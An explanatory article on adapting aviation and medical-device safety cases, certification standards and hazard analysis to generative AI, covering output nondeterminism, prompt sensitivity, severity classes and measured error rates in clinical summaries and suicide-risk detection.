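# Applying Aviation and Medical Safety-Case Methods to Generative AI

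## How aviation and medicine show that a system is safe

An aircraft or a medical device can kill people when it fails, so its maker usually has to give a public authority evidence that it is acceptably safe in one stated use before anyone may use it. Aviation and medicine have each spent decades settling what that evidence should contain. Both fields now face generative models, which are trained models that produce new text, images or other content, usually by drawing each piece from a probability distribution. Some clinics already use such tools to listen to consultations and draft the notes, and engineers and regulators are working out how much of the existing method applies to them.

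### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, described its parts in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), a guidance document on the machines that feed drugs and other fluids into patients. A claim, in the FDA's terms, is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is anything that supports the claim, such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An invented example for a pump might run:

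- Claim: while the pump is stopped, gravity cannot carry the drug into the patient.
- Argument: the drug can flow only through an open tube, and a spring closes a valve on the tube whenever the motor stops.
- Evidence: in bench tests of 200 valves, with the pump mounted as high above the patient as the label allows, no valve leaked.

The argument in the middle line matters most because it links the test results to the claim. Every valve could pass its test and the claim could still be false, because a crack in the tube below the valve would let air in, and the drug already in the tube would drain into the patient. The FDA lists this sort of damage among the causes of uncontrolled flow. A reviewer who sees the argument written out has a fair chance of noticing that it ignores cracks, a much better chance than a reviewer who gets only the test report.

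A real safety case has many layers of claims, from "the pump is safe" down to claims that a single test can settle. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the manufacturer's list of hazards is complete, and its reviewers compare the reasoning with reports about devices already on the market.

The whole structure depends on the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who uses it and under what conditions. A pump that is safe on a ward may be unsafe in a home, where children and pets can get at the parts, a risk the FDA also lists.

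Safety cases began in British heavy industry, first at nuclear sites. They became widely known after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case for its own installation, and the government made this law in 1992. The reasoning was that an operator could obey general rules without asking what might go wrong on its own platform. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted the same approach in Defence Standard 00-56, and researchers at the University of York, including Tim Kelly, developed methods for setting out the arguments. The FDA referred pump makers to both the standard and the York methods.

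### Certification against standards

In civil aviation, an aircraft maker normally gets software certified by meeting the objectives of an agreed standard. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the standards fit together. Engineers begin with the functions of the aircraft and allocate each one to a system. They then work out what would happen if each function failed, rank the effects by severity, and set a maximum probability per flight hour for each failure. The results shape the design of the system, including its backups and monitors. After this, engineers divide the system into pieces of software and hardware, each with its own standard. Each piece also receives an assurance level, which specifies how rigorously it must be developed and depends on the harm its failure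 could cause. In the lighting system that Luettig and colleagues studied, emergency lighting is level A, the strictest, and ordinary cabin lighting is level D.

In a circular quoted by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aviation software, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the software standard DO-178C an "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A maker may propose an alternative, but must persuade the authority that it is good enough.

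Standards and safety cases differ in who argues that a product is safe. A standards committee argues once, for a whole class of products, that certain activities are enough, and each maker then shows that it carried them out. Whoever writes a safety case must make a new argument for one product. Standards save a great deal of labour and are easier to check against, but they become less reliable the less a product resembles those the committee had in mind, which is why the distinction matters for generative models.

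In practice the routes overlap. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, treats compliance records as material for a safety case that the maker then submits. Medicine combines them too. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. For the software in these devices, the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists recommended documents and encourages makers to use two international standards, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304.

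The FDA gave infusion pumps extra attention because it had found repeated problems with their software, reliability, manufacture and ease of use. In some reports the manufacturer could not identify the cause, but later analysis traced many of these cases to the design. The agency therefore recommended that makers organise their 510(k) submissions as a safety case. The recommendation was not legally binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a suggestion.

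In England, a standard called DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to appoint a clinical safety officer, manage clinical risks from design to delivery and write a clinical safety case report. They must also give the report to the hospital or other body that deploys the system. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, medical device makers don't have to share their ISO 14971 files in this way, although they must disclose the risks that remain.

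Health and care bodies must at present "have regard to" DCB0129 and DCB0160, which date from 2009, according to NHS England's 2026 *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is more exact than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Parliament has since changed the underlying Act. Since July 2025 future standards can carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 they can bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, and it set 11 September 2026 as the closing date for its consultation on the revision. The legal distinction makes little difference to a supplier, because the health service expects any product it adopts to meet DCB0129.

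| Standard | Field | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Civil aircraft | Guides the development of aircraft systems |
| ARP4761A | Civil aircraft | Guides the safety assessment, which works out what each failure would do |
| DO-178C | Civil aircraft | Sets objectives for software |
| DO-254 | Civil aircraft | Sets objectives for complex electronic hardware |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Sets out how a maker manages risk |
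| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Sets out how a maker develops and maintains software |
| DCB0129 | Health IT in England | Governs clinical risk management by the manufacturer, including the safety case |
| DCB0160 | Health IT in England | Governs clinical risk management by the organisation that deploys the system |

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers classify failures by cause as random or systematic. A random failure, such as a worn component breaking, occurs at a measurable rate. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. If a programmer forgot about leap years, every copy of the program will work normally until 29 February and then fail.

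This distinction determines whether a maker can multiply failure rates. Suppose a sensor fails in one flight hour out of 10,000. If two such sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, and a maker who needs a lower rate can add a third. A second copy of the leap-year program adds no protection, because both copies stop on the same day. Luettig and colleagues faced this problem with their lighting system, which uses neural networks to recognise the lamps connected to it. A shared fault could put out all the emergency lights at once, so they concluded that parts of the system needed backups of a different design.

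Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a mechanical or electronic system from the known failure rates of its parts and compare it with the target. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to do this for design errors. Aviation relies instead on design assurance, a set of activities throughout development that find and remove errors, so DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ellims (2015) recalled the heads of an FAA certification panel explaining that the agency did not believe anyone could reliably calculate such a probability. They also said that aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours applied only to hardware. Spriggs (2015), an engineer at the British air traffic company NATS, replied that only the severity of a failure determines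 how demanding the software requirements are.

A remembered conversation is weak evidence of an agency's policy, but this one agrees with how the standards fit together. It also clears up a common misreading of tables like the one from Rapita Systems, which lists a failure rate beside each software assurance level. The rate is the target for the failure condition, the event at the aircraft or system level that the software might contribute to, rather than a property of the software itself.

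Leaving software out of the sum gives the same total as assuming that it never fails. Medical practice has often assumed instead that software will fail. FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) reasoned that software failures are "systemic in nature", so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. It therefore advised makers to judge the risk by the severity of the harm, "assuming that the failure will occur".

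The FDA's current guidance, issued in 2023, is milder than the guidance it replaced. The FDA acknowledges that makers often struggle to estimate the probability of a software failure, and warns that an unrealistically low estimate can lead them to choose the wrong safeguards. It suggests that in some cases makers would do better to look for failures that could cause harm than to estimate how likely they are. Where it is appropriate to assume the worst case, makers should set the probability to 1.

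IEC 62304 has changed in a similar way, and people still misquote it. According to an article by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, the 2006 edition required makers to assume a 100 percent probability for any software malfunction that could lead to a hazard. The 2015 amendment removed that requirement. The standard still sets the probability of software failure at 100 percent, but only when the maker decides which of three safety classes the software belongs to. LDRA's *IEC 62304* defines these classes by the worst injury that could result. In the rest of the risk analysis, a maker may use a more realistic figure. The 2015 text is still current, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a second edition may not appear until 2029.

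The Institute thinks that makers can and should estimate the probability that their software will fail. It points out that one successful test run rules out a failure probability of 100 percent. It proposes a ceiling of one failure in 100 uses for new software that was developed following the prescribed process and tested with nearly complete code coverage, and a figure at least ten times lower for software with a good record in service. These figures are rules of thumb, and the Institute concedes that defect rates from the literature cannot prove what a particular product achieves and that the best data come from use in the field, which a new device has not yet had.

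The pessimistic assumption has a practical benefit, whether or not it describes software accurately. A maker who may not argue that a failure is unlikely has to address its consequences. Under IEC 62304, for instance, a maker who wants to move software into a less demanding class has to put a safeguard outside the software. The amount of work then rises with the possible harm, much as it does with assurance levels in aviation. The FDA asks for fuller documentation wherever a software failure could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, and it has makers judge this before they count any safeguards. The two fields therefore assign opposite probabilities to software failure but manage it in much the same way, by requiring more rigorous development where the possible harm is greater.

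### Where a generative model falls

Suppose a hospital uses a generative model to summarise letters, and staff find a wrong dose in 20 of the 1,000 summaries they check. The next 1,000 letters of the same kind would probably produce a similar number of errors. Like the sensor, the model has an error rate, in this case about 2 percent.

However, the model also resembles the leap-year program. Its errors come from the way its developers built and trained it, not from wear, and every copy shares them. A second copy set to check the first could easily repeat its mistakes, so it is wrong to multiply 2 percent by 2 percent as if the copies were independent sensors. The error rate also depends on the mix of letters. If the hospital opens a children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, the old rate may no longer hold.

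The usual treatment of software doesn't fit generative AI well either. Rigorous development works when people have written down what a program should do and can check the code against it. Luettig and colleagues found that current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning, partly because the training data specify the behaviour and partly because inspecting a trained model's internals reveals so little. The pessimistic assumption that software will fail also helps less than usual, because a hospital choosing between models needs to know how often each one makes mistakes. Over 50,000 summaries, a model with a 2 percent error rate is almost certain to make some, and so is one with a rate of 0.02 percent.

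Several writers attribute the problem to unpredictability. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* says that aviation standards assume deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Gigiu (2025) makes the same point about DCB0129 and DCB0160 in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 identified important areas missing from its standards, including AI governance.

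Aviation and medicine both approve equipment full of valves, although nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, so unpredictability alone doesn't prevent approval. Regulators can approve valves because engineers know how often they fail and have grounds for treating one failure as independent of the next. A generative model's error rate can also be measured, but there are no such grounds for treating its errors as independent. It is unclear whether the model's maker can rely on a measured error rate, as a valve maker does, or must show how the design keeps dangerous errors out, as a software maker does. If some of each is needed, it is also unclear what evidence would be enough.

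## Why a generative model's output varies, and which variation matters

If a hospital has a generative model summarize the same letter twice, the summaries will often differ. Some of the difference comes from deliberate random sampling, and some can come from rounding in the hardware. Output also changes when someone rewords the request or when the supplier replaces the model without notice. Because the model accepts any letter and can write almost anything in reply, most of what it might do has never come up in a test. Engineers can easily remove some of this variation, but the variation they can't remove causes most of the difficulty in making a safety case.

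### From scores to a sampled token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the steps. The model takes all the text so far, including what it has just written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

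If token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows the gaps and makes lower-ranked tokens more likely. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

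Suppose a model is drafting a discharge letter and has reached the dose of a drug. Only two tokens are candidates, and the correct dose scores 4 points higher than the wrong one. The formula then gives the wrong dose a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)).

| Temperature | Chance of the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 0 | None |

In the last row, the temperature is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The decoder normally handles this by picking the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which engineers call greedy decoding.

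A 1.8 percent chance of getting a dose wrong adds up, since a letter may contain many doses. If each letter had 20 doses, all as clear-cut as this one, about 30 percent of letters would contain at least one wrong dose at temperature 1, and fewer than 1 percent would at temperature 0.5.

All of this assumes that the correct dose has the higher score. If the wrong dose is 4 points ahead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 makes the model worse, because it goes from writing the correct dose 1.8 percent of the time to never writing it.

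The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. The decoder gives each token a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as the token's probability, and picks the token whose slice contains the generator's number. The same seed and the same probabilities therefore produce the same text every time. An operator can easily remove this source of variation by fixing the seed or by setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding), although Hydari and Iqbal warn that the latter can make the text repetitive.

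### Rounding differences at temperature 0

In practice, temperature 0 often fails to give identical output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment on Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

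The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a score. The lab rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control which other requests are in it.

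*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which two runs diverged. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The gap between the two tokens' scores had moved by about 0.12, which is enough to reverse a near tie. A shift of that size would raise the chance of the wrong dose only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent at temperature 1, and would have no effect at temperature 0.

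Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found the same pattern more generally. They ran four models 50 times per configuration on several kinds of processor and recorded token probabilities instead of the text. Rounding hardly changed probabilities near 0 or 1 and mainly affected those between 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens are plausible. They also point out that rounding can change how tokens rank by probability, which temperature can't.

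Rounding is more likely to do harm indirectly. If it swaps two harmless words early in a letter, every later score depends on slightly different text, and the gap at the dose may no longer be 4. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on final answers by running models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the usual 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the test's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the server load, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

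The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this approach could cut a server's throughput by as much as 74 percent, and they recovered much of the loss by scheduling requests differently. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to slow only the requests that need reproducible output, which would suit a hospital that shares a server with less critical users.

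These guarantees have limits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. The modes mostly worked with one model, but with another, every configuration produced some mismatches. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same. For models that generate images from text, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found the same dependence on batches and reported no known equivalent fix that had been evaluated. A device maker that uses a hosted model usually can't install any of these fixes.

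### Wording, history and silent updates

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still answer differently when the question is reworded. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and ran the local ones with greedy decoding at temperature 0. Even the most capable general-purpose models changed some answers when the rewording kept the clinical meaning. Swapping "pneumothorax" for "collapsed lung" had little effect, but changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" was in the group of rewordings that had the largest effect.

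The wording of a prompt can change a model's output far more than random sampling does. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, an audit of how models rate people and AI systems, repeated each prompt at temperature 0.7. The results from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats correlated at 0.98. The average correlation was only 0.53 between different wordings of the prompt and 0.56 between English and Chinese. Rating is a very different task from dosing, but a maker who ran only the repeats would have thought the models very stable.

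*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which the performance of clinical models also varied, by 8 to 50 percent with phrasing and by 5 to 18 percent with the order of the information. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied patients' questions about treatments, using 6,614 pairs tied to abstracts of clinical trials. They found no significant interaction between framing (positive or negative) and language style (technical or plain), so there is no sign that using technical language reduces the effect of framing.

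Conversation history also affects the output, because the model computes its scores from its whole input, including earlier messages, the system's standing instructions and any retrieved documents. The same question asked in two conversations is therefore part of two different inputs. A maker can record the whole input and replay it after an incident, but the next user will still supply a new one.

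No developer would want to remove this sensitivity altogether. "Allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, but they should produce different summaries. The developer has to decide which changes in the input should alter the output, and can't do that through server settings.

Users can mistake a silent model update for randomness. According to *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, users can't always see when a supplier has released a new version, which can answer an identical prompt differently. In safety terms, the supplier has changed the product, and a maker can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the model.

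### Unlimited inputs and outputs

Hydari and Iqbal note that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the tests anyone could run, and the incoming letters could be just as varied.

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, notes that a chatbot that accepts free text might suggest diagnoses from a combination of laboratory results, vital signs and history that never came up during development. The FDA adds that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. Without a well-defined intended use, it is hard to determine how risky the device is and which rules apply to it.

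This last source differs from the others because it would remain even if no output ever changed. Nobody has written down what the right output is for most of the inputs that the model will accept. The remedies also become more expensive as they move from the server to the product itself:

| Source of variation | What removes or limits it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature 0 or a fixed seed | Almost none |
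| Rounding | Software that adds in a fixed order | From 4 percent more time per token to most of the server's throughput |
| Wording and history | Fixed forms and prompts, further training | Less freedom for users, and some sensitivity remains |
| Silent updates | The maker's own copy, or a contract for a fixed version | Hosting, and a delay before improvements arrive |
| Unlimited inputs and outputs | A narrower product | Much of the versatility that made the model attractive |

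### Whether randomness prevents certification

*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists "non-deterministic outputs" among the features that challenge the rules for medical devices, and adds that the problem persists at temperature 0. This fairly describes most hosted services, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why approval is difficult, as an example without randomness shows.

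Suppose 1,000 letters each contain one dose. In 980 of them the correct dose is 4 points ahead, and in the other 20 the wrong dose is 4 points ahead. At temperature 1 the model gets about 37 letters wrong. About 18 of these are unlucky draws from the 980, and the rest come from the group of 20, nearly all of which are wrong. If the hospital runs the letters again, a different 18 or so from the 980 will be wrong, along with almost the same letters from the 20.

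The unlucky draws behave like random failures and are independent between runs if each uses a fresh seed. If the hospital ran every letter three times and took the majority answer, it would cut these failures from about 18 to 1, and temperature 0 would remove them. The 20 misranked letters are systematic failures. A majority vote would not fix them, and at temperature 0 the model would get them wrong every time.

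The hospital now has a model that writes the same summary of the same letter every time, so anyone can repeat the test and get the same 20 errors. This is useful, but the hospital still can't tell from it which of next month's letters the model will get wrong. Qin and colleagues' definition of deterministic inference explicitly allows a system to produce the wrong tokens.

Tests of ordinary software also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but an engineer can read the code. If a program multiplies body weight by a fixed factor, a correct result at 60 kg is good evidence about 61 kg, because the same line of code handles both. Aviation also checks that the tests have exercised every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check is uninformative for a neural network, because every input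 exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage. This is also true of a network with no randomness.

The three authors, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, argue that the outputs of trained models are "neither random nor unpredictable" and that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs. Their main example is a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is small, only gives advice, and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Regulators will begin with models of this general type. The European regulator will start with models trained offline on labelled examples, and the FAA with models that don't change after deployment.

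The claim is plausible for a network like this. Its inputs are presumably quantities such as weight and altitude, so two inputs are similar when their numbers are close. The maker can test at small intervals across the declared range and compare each answer with the older algorithm's. The maker still has to demonstrate consistency, though, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that trained models can be sensitive to small variations.

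The claim does not carry over to language models in general. With sampling and rounding under control, a language model responds consistently to identical inputs, but its answers to similar inputs can still differ, as the flipped answers in *PSF-Med* show. It is also unclear what "similar" would mean. The two penicillin phrases are close in spelling but opposite in meaning, and "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" are synonyms that look nothing alike.

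Making the output repeatable is still worth the money in most cases, because investigators can replay a failure and testers need only one run per input. But it hides near ties. If two doses have almost equal scores, repeated runs at temperature 1 will soon produce both, whereas a model at temperature 0 writes the same one every time, with no sign that the other scored almost as high. A maker can recover this information by recording the token probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest using them to judge from a single run how exposed an output is to rounding.

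Randomness can be an obstacle for makers who rent a hosted model, because an authority may insist on repeatable tests that the supplier can't provide. They can avoid this by changing supplier or running a model themselves. Every maker, however, has the problem of letters it hasn't tested. A maker can estimate an error rate from a sample of real letters, whether or not the output is random, but the rate is only an average, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular summary contains an error.

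## Finding and ranking the hazards of open-ended output

An average error rate counts every error alike, whether a medical summary misspells a street name or gives ten times the right dose. Before testing anything, safety engineers in aviation and medicine therefore list what could go wrong, rank each hazard by the harm it could do, and decide how rare it must be.

### Severity classes and failure-rate targets

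Aircraft engineers list hazards in a functional hazard assessment, where they work out what would happen if each function failed. One function can fail in very different ways. If one of the two airspeed displays goes blank, the pilots can read the other. If both displays show the same wrong speed and no alarm sounds, the pilots may fly too slowly to stay in the air. Engineers treat these as separate failure conditions, and for each they consider the stage of flight, the warnings the crew would get and the mistakes the crew might make in response.

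Each failure condition gets a severity class, which determines how often it may occur. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on the safety of aircraft systems, has five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
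| Major | Physical distress and possibly injuries, significantly more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure is one in a billion. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in all. A catastrophic failure condition that just met the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of happening to any of them in that time.

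According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The target therefore depends on knowing roughly how many such conditions there are. With 10,000 of them, each would have to be 100 times rarer to keep the total the same.

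The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, even if the design meets the probability target. It also generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure condition is this improbable, and it is uncertain whether any amount of testing could confirm such a rate.

The same assessment works, up to a point, for a hospital tool that summarises letters. One of its functions is to list the patient's medicines. A missing list is a minor failure, because the doctor will probably notice and open the letter. If the list looks normal but contains a wrong dose, the patient could die, which aviation would class as a hazardous failure.

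However, aviation's classes describe the effect of one event on one aircraft. A model that misreads an abbreviation may repeat the mistake in every letter that contains it, and harm dozens of patients one at a time in different hospitals. This failure is hazardous if each letter is assessed separately, but catastrophic if the fault in the model is assessed as a whole, because it could kill more than one person. The choice changes the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100, and the aviation rules give no guidance on it because they were written for aircraft.

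### Probability of harm under ISO 14971

Medical device makers trace hazards from a device's intended use to the patient. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) sets out the standard's terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

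Makers often split that probability in two, as contributors to *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among regulatory specialists, describe. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

Suppose the hospital's model writes a wrong dose in 2 percent of summaries, and doctors miss one in 20 of these errors. The patient then receives the wrong dose in 0.1 percent of cases, which is P1. If one in ten of those patients is harmed, P2 is 10 percent and the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per summary. A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year should expect to harm about five patients a year.

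Splitting the probability shows the maker where a safeguard would help. If doctors missed only one error in 100, the expected number would fall from five patients to one, with no change to the model. But the calculation also assumes that doctors catch dangerous errors as often as harmless ones. A doctor may notice a dose of 5,000 mg but miss one of 50 mg that should have been 5 mg, so the maker needs a separate estimate of how often doctors miss dangerous errors.

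The manufacturer then weighs the probability against the severity, often by plotting them on a chart. Medicine has no universal limit like aviation's one in a billion. According to van Vroonhoven, the manufacturer's top management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking account of regulations, international standards, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. The risk management plan must include the resulting criteria, and a chart alone is not enough.

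ISO 14971 doesn't require the use of P1 and P2. In the same discussion, Bills (2023) explained that they began as a teaching aid to show that the probability of a failure differs from the probability of harm. He said makers should use numbers only when they have enough confidence in the data, and otherwise describe the probability in words. ISO's companion guidance to the standard (2020) includes a section on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

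### Scoring the errors in clinical summaries

Assessors can use failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to rank failures without measuring the probability of harm. They list the ways something can fail, known as failure modes, and score each for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect.

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to summaries written by a language model. Eight experts from several disciplines used the literature and brainstorming to define 14 failure modes, grouped them into categories, and gave each of the three dimensions a five-point scale. Reviewers then applied the scheme to 36 discharge summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

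The reviewers worked independently in two rounds. By the second round, their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and good on severity and detectability. This agreement is encouraging, because a scale is of little use if doctors score the same error differently. The reviewers rated the scheme's usability at 79.2 out of 100. However, four patients cover very few illnesses, and some of the improvement between rounds may have come from practice. Agreement also doesn't show that the panel thought of every failure mode.

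*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler scale to far more text. Fifty doctors were recruited to check 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two reviewers compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

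The reviewers found hallucinations, meaning statements that the transcript didn't support, in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47 percent. Of these, 43 percent were fabrications, and the rest involved negation, context or causality. The reviewers rated 84 of the hallucinations as major. They also found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major. Major hallucinations and omissions total 370, or about four for every five notes, even though hallucinations appeared in only 1.47 percent of sentences.

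That average covers 18 versions of the prompt and workflow. With one structured prompt, 25 notes contained 28 major errors. A revised prompt reduced that to 11. When the developers instead had the model extract the facts before writing the note, the number rose to 72. A hazard ranking therefore applies to a particular version of the product, and developers have to check it again even after a change meant to improve the product.

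Traditionally, assessors multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy checks, describes several weaknesses of this number. It cites a study in which the results varied tenfold, and notes that this happens even among experienced assessors. Multiplication magnifies small disagreements. If one assessor scores a failure 2 on all three scales and another scores it 4, the products are 8 and 64.

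Very different risks can also get the same number. An error with severity 5 and occurrence 1 scores the same as one with severity 1 and occurrence 5, if both are equally hard to detect. According to the report, setting a fixed limit for different institutions to share is problematic because the number doesn't correspond to an absolute probability. A team can still use the scores to decide which errors to tackle first, but it needs probabilities to argue that harm is rarer than some limit.

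### A simulation of suicide-risk failures

*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* offers a way to estimate such probabilities for a chatbot whose user may be suicidal. The researchers tested 14 open models, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on detecting suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and conversations that resembled therapy. The last two matter because a general chatbot can start acting as a therapist. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, warn that language models often do this without regulatory oversight, and that the documented harms include suicides.

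Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, generated the test data, and psychiatrists verified it. The researchers used each model's false-negative rate, the share of cases it should have flagged but missed, to estimate P1 and P2. Multiplying the lowest estimates together, and then the highest, gives the outer limits of the probability of harm:

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.0×10⁻⁸ | 2.6×10⁻⁴ |
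| P2 | 7.1×10⁻⁵ | 9.6×10⁻³ |
| P1 × P2 | 1.4×10⁻¹² | 2.5×10⁻⁶ |

The limits range from about 1 in 700 billion to 1 in 400,000. The model with the highest P1 may not have the highest P2, so possibly no model reaches either limit.

These products also apply only once a hazard exists, because the study defines P1 as the likelihood that a hazard progresses to a hazardous situation. To get a rate of harm per conversation, a maker would still have to multiply the result by how often the hazard arises among its own users.

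The lowest values of P1 deserve particular suspicion. No test of ordinary size could directly show a rate of 2 in 100 million, so such a figure presumably comes from multiplying several estimates. That is valid only if the failures are independent, but several detectors may well miss the same veiled message.

The results also depend on how closely the synthetic messages resemble real ones. The language model that generated them did well on neutral content but often erred on suicidal thoughts and therapy-like interactions, so the psychiatrists' corrections mattered most in the most dangerous cases.

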